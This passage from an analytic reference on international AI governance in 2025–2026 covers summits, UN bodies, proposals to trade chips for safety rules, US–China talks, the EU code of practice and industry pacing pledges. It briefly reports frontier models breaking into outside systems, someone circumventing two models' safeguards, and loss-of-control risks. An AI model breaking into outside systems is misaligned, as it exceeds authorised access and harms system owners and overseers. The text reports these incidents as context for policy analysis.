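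On 12 February, the United States voted against the appointment of the UN scientific panel. On 20 February, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. The summit's declaration came out the next day with American support. This suggests that the Trump administration will accept many subjects in a voluntary text but objects to giving the UN a role in overseeing AI.

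### From safety institutes to measurement

Governments also narrowed the work of the network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to create the network. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* describes its aim as building a common understanding of AI safety and aligning work on research, standards and testing. The leaders also suggested that the institutes might share information about models' risks and monitor harms and safety incidents.

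The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The national institutes then began to change their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

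Under its new name, the network kept the work that both sceptical and worried governments have reason to want, since sceptics still need to know whether a model is reliable enough to buy and worried governments need to measure dangerous skills. The United States stayed in the network, and its renamed centre continued to test models. Tanner and colleagues report that the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate models before release.

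The network gave up part of its claim to say what should be done about the results. If a model scores 60 out of 100 for skill at cyberattacks, as in the earlier example, members can check each other's tests and confirm the score. Deciding whether that score makes the model too dangerous to release is a matter of safety policy, which the new name leaves out. A strict reading of the name also excludes monitoring incidents, although governments had little independent information about the breaches of July 2026.

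This may still have been a good exchange. Agreed measurements would make it easier to write a rule with a capability threshold later. Without the United States, the network would also have lost the government with the closest access to most frontier developers. But the exchange would be a bad one if governments treated the measurements as a substitute for deciding how much danger to accept.

### What developing countries sought at the United Nations

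Many countries wanted to take part in the discussion as much as they wanted a particular text. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. That September, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all UN members. They also asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways of financing AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries.

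The General Assembly set up both bodies through Resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote in August 2025. The Dialogue cannot make rules. Each session ends with a summary by its two chairs, so a government can take part without accepting any of the conclusions.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It was the first forum on this subject to which all 193 UN members were invited. The agenda covered AI's opportunities, unequal access between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during a six-month consultation. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

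Some countries seeking capacity-building need cheaper computing power or reliable internet access, and others need engineers, data in their own languages and officials who can evaluate a product before buying it. The UN panel added that countries lack the capacity to influence how AI develops, which access to finished models would not give them. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported guaranteed access for developing countries. He had earlier called in New Delhi for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing.

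Because their priorities differ, richer and developing countries could make an exchange like the one between the worried and sceptical states in the previous section. Richer governments could supply computing power and training in return for support for a testing rule. But no one in Geneva made either conditional on the other. Developing countries could ask for capacity-building without accepting any safety obligation, and rich countries could support it in speeches without paying for it.

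The Dialogue drew broader attendance than any of the summits but produced no substantive obligations. The US sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In a later discussion among policy experts, some saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

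Support from developing countries could still matter. Few of them have frontier developers to regulate, but they have most of the votes in the General Assembly, and their governments can set conditions on the AI systems they buy. Their support is therefore more useful to a safety coalition that needs votes and markets than to one that needs control over the companies that train the models.

### The Security Council meeting

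The Security Council took up a much narrower question on 23 September 2026. A European diplomat told Reuters that the main aim was to draw attention to the risk of losing control of AI in ways that threaten international security. The diplomat's example, reported in the Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, was interacting algorithms that trigger a war. At the Council's first meeting on AI's risks, in 2023, China had warned against a "runaway horse", and the United States against using AI for censorship and repression.

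Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio spoke at the 2026 meeting. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Amodei made the most specific requests, asking for common standards for testing and verification, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons.

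The governments split differently than they had in Paris. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France called for an international framework and Britain said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. China wanted stronger regulation and an emergency response mechanism. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice.

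The Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, which neither the summits nor the Geneva Dialogue can do. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, which the Seoul ministers cited, it required all states to take measures to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The Council has fewer positions to reconcile because its agenda is narrow and it has only 15 members. But the United States and the other four permanent members can each veto a resolution, so US opposition alone is enough to block a global regulator. The September meeting was a briefing, and press accounts of it mention no resolution.

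### Narrower texts in autumn 2026

Two declarations that season were also mostly about safety. The Call for Control came out two days before the Council met, and the Élysée published Macron's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The Paris Call shows how much the French agenda had changed in 21 months. Its signatories treat evaluation, incident reporting, risk management and verification as urgent. The text still begins with AI's economic and social benefits, but it omits the separate programmes on energy and jobs that France had promoted in 2025.

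The diplomacy around these texts still covered AI's benefits. Libnanews reports that at the Paris Call meeting the British government paired cooperation on risk with AI's promise for treating cancer and dementia. The United States was meanwhile gathering support for a different agenda, and in June had joined 34 other countries in a statement favouring AI-led growth.

The new safety texts had far fewer government signatories than the New Delhi declaration, which 86 countries signed in February. The Call had 22 leaders, and the Dutch copy of the Paris Call lists nine governments. But the new texts also contained more demands, including testing and shutdown mechanisms, and their organisers approached governments that were likely to agree instead of inviting everyone to a summit. Either difference could explain the smaller numbers, even if the narrower agenda drove no one away.

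Between February and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that in September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. The heads of several AI companies then called for slower development. Nobody can know how many leaders would have signed the Call in February, but these events probably also made governments more willing to concentrate on safety, since the signatories cited the incidents and similar warnings.

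### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The four summits differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show the effect of a wider agenda. Each had a different host and guest list, and the US and British governments changed between Seoul and Paris. The United States endorsed declarations at three of the four summits and refused at Paris. A single refusal placed at random would have a one in four chance of falling on Paris, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that something about the Paris text caused the refusal.

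The same American and British leaders were in office for the Paris and New Delhi summits, which makes the two easier to compare, but the summits differed in other ways. During the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, so the United States had a reason to avoid embarrassing its host. A government may endorse a text because of its relations with the organiser rather than because of the text's content.

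A better test would be to offer the same governments a narrow and a wide version of one obligation at about the same time, which none of the summits did. The closest case is Bletchley, where 28 countries endorsed the general declaration but only ten joined the statement on testing. However, the two texts differed in how demanding they were as well as in their subject, and the British organisers chose who attended each session.

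## Safety rules exchanged for chips, AI access and trade terms

Some scholars have proposed agreements in which one state accepts limits or inspections in exchange for something another state controls, such as chips or access to AI models. The summits and the Geneva Dialogue did not attempt such an exchange. The scholars' usual precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and combined a ban on new nuclear powers with a promise of civilian nuclear technology.

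### What the nuclear treaty's members gave and got

The treaty let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, at least for a time. They promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian nuclear material. In return, members promised to share civilian nuclear technology as fully as possible, though exporters agreed to supply the non-nuclear states only under inspection.

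Of the promises in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the promise not to acquire weapons has been kept best. About 190 states have joined the treaty, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, but neither completed a weapon.

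The nuclear powers have done less of what they promised. World stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But none of the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has disarmed, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Members received reactors, training and medical technology, but suppliers restrict sales of uranium enrichment equipment, which can also produce bomb material. In 2008 the suppliers agreed to sell civilian technology to India, which had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, so India received much of the benefit without giving up its arsenal.

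It is hard to tell how much the offer of technology increased members' restraint. Most had no plans for a weapon in 1968, and each also gained from its neighbours' promises not to build one. The suppliers may have given many states technology in exchange for restraint they would have shown anyway.

### How AI differs from uranium

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, but private companies own most frontier models and design the chips that train them. A government can ban these companies' exports more easily than it can promise another state a supply, because the companies set their own prices and choose their customers.

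Models are also easy to copy, unlike nuclear fuel, which a reactor uses up and inspectors can weigh. Anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) can copy them at almost no cost and keep them after breaking an agreement, so weights are a poor thing to offer in a conditional deal. Chips are better because they are physical and a buyer soon needs newer ones. Hosted access is also better because the model stays on the developer's servers.

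Almost any large company can use AI, while few ever needed enriched uranium. Offering chips and AI access in return for safety rules therefore appeals to more states than offering uranium did, but a supplier also loses more sales by withholding them. Inspectors cannot tell from a chip purchase whether the buyer plans to run a bank's customer service or train a frontier model.

AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. He and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on large amounts of computing power. He accepts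 that the case for his proposals weakens if developers find ways to train frontier models with far fewer chips or to spread the training across many small sites.

### Two proposals to trade chips for regulation

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. As Hatz summarises it, member states would commit to regulating frontier AI development at home, sharing the benefits of AI broadly, and jointly restricting the supply of essential inputs, mainly chips, to states that don't join. A state that joins therefore gets technology in exchange for regulating its developers. If it later stopped regulating them, the other members would presumably treat it as an outsider and stop supplying it.

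Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would set safety standards for frontier training and check that each state enforces them. Only states that passed could import the most advanced chips in large quantities. A state that lost its supply could regain it by complying again. Belfield borrows the condition on imports from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports depend on inspection.

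He would build the system in four stages:

1. Producers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and suppliers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start it.
2. Suppliers keep records of who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chips carry built-in security features, which could include a way to verify their location.
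4. Suppliers withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The first three stages would also help the United States enforce its existing export controls, so it has reasons to build them even if the fourth never happens. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies and exclude China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fears of espionage.

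A state that breaches the rules loses its supply of new chips, a penalty that grows as its existing chips go out of date. If rivals double their computing power each year, a state that starts level with them has about 70% of their power six months after losing its supply, and an eighth after three years. Frontier models take months to train, so a state could break the rules, finish a dangerous model with the chips it already had and suffer the main penalty later. The threat of a cutoff is therefore more effective against a long programme of unregulated development than against a single reckless training run.

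Belfield concedes that states might see the agreement as unfair in the same way as the nuclear treaty, because it allows some states a capability that it denies to others. He expects resistance from large importers that lack effective rules for frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. China might see the agreement as hostile. He replies that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

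That reply has weakened since 2024, because China can now buy one fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, under licence. When President Trump announced the sales in December 2025, he asked for 25% of the revenue rather than a safety rule.

### Sharing benefits with states that have no frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developers to regulate, but Belfield argues that they could become "compute havens". A country with cheap electricity and weak rules could attract developers who want to avoid inspection, as tax havens attract companies avoiding tax. Offering such countries benefits for accepting safeguards would secure their promise not to become havens. Belfield's proposed agency would therefore have a dual mandate like the IAEA's, promoting access to AI while checking that members follow the safeguards.

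The supplier could offer chips, hosted access or money, which differ in how easily it can withdraw them after a breach. It can cut off hosted access in a day. It cannot easily recover chips it has delivered, though it can refuse to replace them, and it cannot recover money the recipient has spent. Hosted access is therefore the easiest benefit to make conditional, but it leaves the recipient most dependent on the supplier.

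On 12 June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited national security concerns after someone reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic thought the action was unwarranted but complied by disabling both models worldwide. Foreign customers lost access even though they had broken no agreement. A government that had accepted inspections in return for such access would want assurance that it could not lose access in the same way.

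### Access and leadership at Evian

Five days later the G7 leaders met about a dozen technology executives over lunch at Evian in France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* describes the meeting using anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and a chip trade that excluded China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead the coalition.

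President Macron strongly urged the United States to share its best AI models, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He welcomed its recognition that such models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American companies could lose value if they could switch off access like a light, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

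The proposals at Evian contained most elements of Chips for Peace, including access for members, a shared chip supply and the exclusion of an outsider. But in these accounts nobody made access conditional on accepting a safety rule, and the lunch ended without binding commitments. France had little to offer in the way of new safety rules, because the EU's AI Act already regulated developers there.

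The scholars' proposals assume that the states controlling the chips want safety rules and that other states need persuading. In 2026, however, the United States controlled the chips and the leading models but opposed international rules, while many of the governments asking for rules depended on American supply. A government in that position has to offer Washington something rather than withhold something. It could offer access to its market or, in a few cases, control over part of the supply chain. Belfield lists Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, along with the United States, as the countries where the critical chip companies are concentrated.

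### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States was already asking other governments for supply chain help through Pax Silica, the group India joined during the New Delhi summit. On 15 November 2026, members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

Reports differ on how many governments signed. Anews, citing the US State Department, names ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) gives a total of nine, citing the Financial Times, but does not name them. The list of ten is better evidence because readers can check each name. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

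As reported, the agreement concerns security of supply, not the safety of AI models. The signatories aim to protect sensitive technologies, energy, transport and digital infrastructure, and to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers. They also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. The reports mention no duty to test models, report incidents or keep the ability to shut a system down.

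The declaration could still affect a later safety agreement. Three of the five countries on Belfield's list signed it at the start, and a group that already coordinates its supply chains could add a safety condition to its exports. But it is easier to impose a condition on a country before it joins. The United Arab Emirates, one of the importers Belfield expected to resist, has since joined, apparently without having to accept rules on frontier AI. Britain and Japan also gave their support without getting a safety rule in return, so they have less to bargain with.

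Joining did not guarantee chips either. The day after Singapore signed, the United States announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore would need a licence.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. AI, trade and chips came up around all three meetings, so the talks are the best available test of whether the two largest AI powers will exchange concessions on one of these issues for concessions on another.

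The US and Chinese governments described the May summit differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new bodies to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that Washington had issued no parallel statement, and traces the dialogue to trade negotiations led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

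In September both governments announced the dialogue, under different names. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while Chinese accounts call it an AI dialogue. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, according to CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion*. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so the different names probably don't mean that the two sides plan to discuss different systems.

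The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that they did not specify which incidents would justify using it, what information they would share or when the channel would open. A government could therefore leave an attack like the one on Hugging Face unreported without clearly violating the agreement.

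| Meeting | AI | Trade | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Government dialogue, announced by China | 200 Boeing aircraft; at least $17 billion a year of US farm goods to 2028; boards of trade and investment | None in the White House fact sheet |
| Washington, September | Dialogue on risks and benefits; incident channel | Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way; at least 10 million tonnes of US coal in both 2027 and 2028; trade truce extended to 10 January 2027 | No concession reported |
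| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent | Tariff cuts not yet final; Trump asks for more farm purchases | New US restrictions take effect on the day of the meeting |

The account of November's AI outcome came mainly from Bessent. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second version would still let an AI system choose and attack a single target in a minor clash without human involvement.

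China's account of the meeting was more general. According to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm a specific promise about military operations.

The promise, if both sides made it, extends the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi from nuclear weapons to other major operations. It probably requires little change from either side, because US Defense Department policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, and few generals would want a machine to start a war on its own.

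Trump may also have agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the evidence is weak. The phrase comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a news aggregator's account of an interview Trump gave to NBC. In the interview, he added that the leaders "didn't get into the definition". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, citing Reuters, reports only that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted moderate AI regulation for safety and would work on it together. On the same trip, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Even if the NBC account is right, the guardrails were undefined, so neither country could tell whether it was complying with them.

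### Whether one subject depended on another

The AI and trade talks were closely connected in their organisation. Bessent worked on both, and *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry listed the AI dialogue among ten results of the trade talks. A negotiator with authority over both subjects could have offered tariff cuts in exchange for a safety rule, but this evidence does not show that Bessent did so.

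Events in November suggest that the AI items did not depend on chips or tariffs. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. It required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met, and Bessent still announced the military understanding. The tariff cuts were also unfinished. If China's cooperation on AI had been conditional on chips or tariffs, China would have had good reason to withhold that cooperation that week.

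The United States and China sometimes link concessions on different subjects, but neither of the two examples below included an AI safety rule. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded with controls on rare earths, and both sides shelved the measures as part of a truce. According to Guo Shan, a research economist whom CNA quotes, China also wants lower US tariffs on its consumer goods before it commits to buying more farm products.

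The presidents may have agreed on conditions in private, but the AI promises required so little of both countries that neither should have needed anything in return. Keeping the promises separate from any deal on chips also protects them from a dispute over chips, as with the incident-reporting duty in the earlier example.

AI safety, chips and trade still affect one another through overall US-China relations. Trump put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen meeting, according to US media, and said it would be unwise to "insult China just before you get there". Guo thought AI safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, partly because Chinese officials no longer knew whom to talk to in Washington.

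Trading chips for safety commitments would also require someone to certify that the buyer was complying. Asia Society argues that neither the US nor China has a body for this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models but has no power to regulate them, while the agencies with more authority know less about testing. China has not clearly given any body the power to evaluate frontier models. Both governments would have to build this capacity, or trust someone else's, before they could make chip shipments depend on test results.

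The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14–15 December. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026) lists the main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies, so AI could be discussed, but alongside a call for fewer rules. There is little time for a larger bargain, because the trade truce expires on 10 January and Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. A bill already before Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, so Beijing has reason to doubt any promise about chips that legislators could undo.

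### Whether paying in chips defeats the purpose

Chips are an awkward thing to offer in exchange for safety commitments because they help the recipient develop the capability those commitments are meant to restrain. Nuclear suppliers made a similar mistake. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. In 1974, India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

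Narrowing the gap between rivals could be dangerous. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, modelled a technology race and found particular dangers when competitors were closely matched. They also found that spending on safety could increase overall risk if it encouraged developers to release less mature systems sooner. A state that got both chips and safety techniques could therefore become more dangerous even if it used the techniques sincerely.

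Defenders of the exchange can reply that the buyer will get more capable anyway. Whether this rescues the deal depends on three quantities. Let *r* be the chance of a disaster from the buyer's AI programme without a deal, and *R* the higher chance if it gets the chips and ignores the rule. If the buyer keeps the rule, it removes a share *k* of that danger. The deal makes a disaster less likely only if the chance that the buyer keeps the rule is greater than

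(1 − *r*/*R*) / *k*

Suppose the chance of harm is 10% without a deal and 16% if the buyer gets chips with no safety rule, and that following the rule would halve the 16% to 8%. The supplier should then sell only if it thinks the buyer is more than 75% likely to comply. If the buyer could get chips elsewhere, raising the chance of harm without a deal to 14%, the likelihood of compliance only needs to be more than 25%. Whether to sell therefore depends largely on what the buyer could do without the deal.

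Chinese commentators say that further curbs will only push their companies to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). They have an interest in saying so, since they want the curbs lifted. Bessent's account partly supports them. He said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, but that it was "probably many years behind". If he is right about both, the United States can't get much in return for H200s because China does not want many of them. More advanced chips would be worth more to China, but they would also do more to close the gap. Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could be sold in China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

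Belfield replies that chips need replacing, so a supplier keeps some influence after the first shipment. That influence lasts only while the buyer has no alternative supplier, and a buyer that expects to be cut off has a strong reason to develop one. Offering safety technology instead of chips would carry less risk, though still some, given the results of Stafford and colleagues. Safety technology is also difficult to share. Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, found that in past nuclear safety cooperation, transfers of complex technology needed a high degree of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

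A supplier could avoid most of this difficulty by offering something unrelated to AI in exchange for safety rules. In 2026 the two governments discussed tariff cuts on toys, small appliances, wood and cosmetics, which would not help anyone train a model. Neither government is known to have asked for a safety rule in return for the cuts.

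## What AI firms receive for accepting obligations

Governments can offer one another chips or lower tariffs in return for signing an agreement. Companies accept safety obligations for other reasons. Some want to please customers or employees, but a firm that bargains over an obligation usually wants one or more of four things.

*Legal certainty* means knowing in advance what a regulator will accept. Suppose a law requires a developer to manage severe risks but doesn't specify how. If the developer invents its own method, it spends 3 units and runs a 30% risk of a fine of 20 units, for an expected cost of 9. A method the regulator has approved costs 5 units but cuts the risk of a fine to 5%, for an expected cost of 6. The developer chooses the approved method, though it is more demanding, because its expected cost is lower.

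*Assurance about rivals* matters when a firm can afford a duty only if its competitors bear it too. In the first example in this reference, neither developer would test its models unless the other did, but both earned more when both tested. *Protection from competition law* would let rivals assure each other directly by agreeing on tests or release dates without risking a lawsuit. *Lighter or uniform regulation* might mean a modest duty instead of a strict one, or one national rule instead of many state laws.

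### What signing the European code brings

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI mainly offers legal certainty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) to document them and to have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the European Commission published the code, which describes in three chapters how to meet them:

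- **Transparency.** Developers fill in a standard form on each model's design, training data and energy use. They give the information to regulators on request, and part of it to companies that build on the model.
- **Copyright.** Developers collect only web content that they can lawfully access, and obey machine-readable signals that tell crawlers to stay away. They also try to stop models from reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints.
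- **Safety and security.** This chapter is only for the most capable models. Developers assess four dangers before release: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission says it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, while other developers must explain their own methods and can expect more questions. The Commission can also treat a company's commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. It promised to treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith during the first year, before its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

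These benefits depend on how strictly the regulator enforces the law behind the code. If the regulator in the example above were so lax that the developer's own method carried only a 5% risk of a fine, that method would cost 4 in total, compared with 6 for the approved one. The developer would then not sign.

About two dozen companies had signed the whole code when the duties took effect, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Canada's Cohere, and Europe's Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Most of the others were small European firms. No Chinese developer was on the list, which is still open to new signatories.

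### How the European drafts changed

Independent experts wrote the code in consultation with about 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and finished the code in July, two months late. Meta complained in February that the requirements were unworkable, and the US government wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the code. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the third draft was too weak because it made the assessment of several risks optional.

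Earlier drafts of the code required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The final code does not list discrimination among the four risks that every signatory must assess. It does restore some of what civil society groups had asked for, by requiring developers to consider threats to fundamental rights when they decide which other risks to examine.

The experts also weakened the copyright chapter after the third draft. That draft asked developers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether datasets they obtained from others had been collected in line with website owners' wishes, but the final code dropped this duty. Groups representing authors and publishers called the result a missed opportunity.

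Outside evaluation of the most capable models remained a requirement. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they search for evaluators and can't find any. Both exceptions are open to dispute, but a developer can't just decide that its own tests are enough.

### Signing one chapter out of three

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Two weeks later, xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright chapter an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the code harmed innovation. xAI must still obey the Act's rules on copyright and transparency, but it has to show by other means that it does.

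Letting firms sign the code's chapters separately can gain some signatures and lose others. Suppose one firm values the safety chapter at +2, copyright at −3 and transparency at −1. It would refuse the whole code, because the total is −2, but would sign the safety chapter alone. A second firm values safety at +3 and the other two chapters at −1 each. It would sign the whole code, because the total is +1, but if it could choose, it would sign only the safety chapter.

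xAI behaved like the first firm. The large developers did not behave like the second. Google, for example, said publicly that parts of the code might depart from EU copyright law or expose trade secrets, and signed all three chapters anyway. Separating the chapters thus seems to have gained one important signature on safety at little cost. Meta could also have signed the safety chapter alone and did not, so its objections must have gone beyond copyright and transparency.

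Two companies are not much evidence, and separating the chapters had unusually few drawbacks under the AI Act, because a firm that skips the copyright chapter still has a legal duty to respect copyright. If the code were not backed by law, a firm that skipped a chapter would have no obligation on that subject, and more firms might have followed xAI.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

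The change is easy to defend from one company's point of view, because a developer that stops alone loses sales and may leave the field to less careful firms. But if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one could have a significant lead at any time. In a close race none would, and the promise would lapse for all of them.

In July 2026, senior staff from several leading AI developers signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

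In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, much like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, but the second requires their agreement.

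Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and said his company would also admit such evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI matched the step Anthropic was already taking alone, and Musk named no policy.

Evaluators inside the companies would make it easier for rivals to trust one another. In the two-developer example, each firm earns 45 if both test, and a firm that skips the tests while its rival runs them earns 55. Suppose each promises to test as long as the other does. If the rival discovers the cheating early and stops testing too, the cheat earns only 30. With a chance of discovery *m*, cheating is worth

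55 − 25*m*

which is less than 45 only if *m* is above 40%. Rivals who know little about each other's laboratories may put the chance lower than that. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and they would help most if they told the other companies, or a regulator, what they found.

A law would give firms the same assurance without a pact. Amodei's essay, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.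 He also reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

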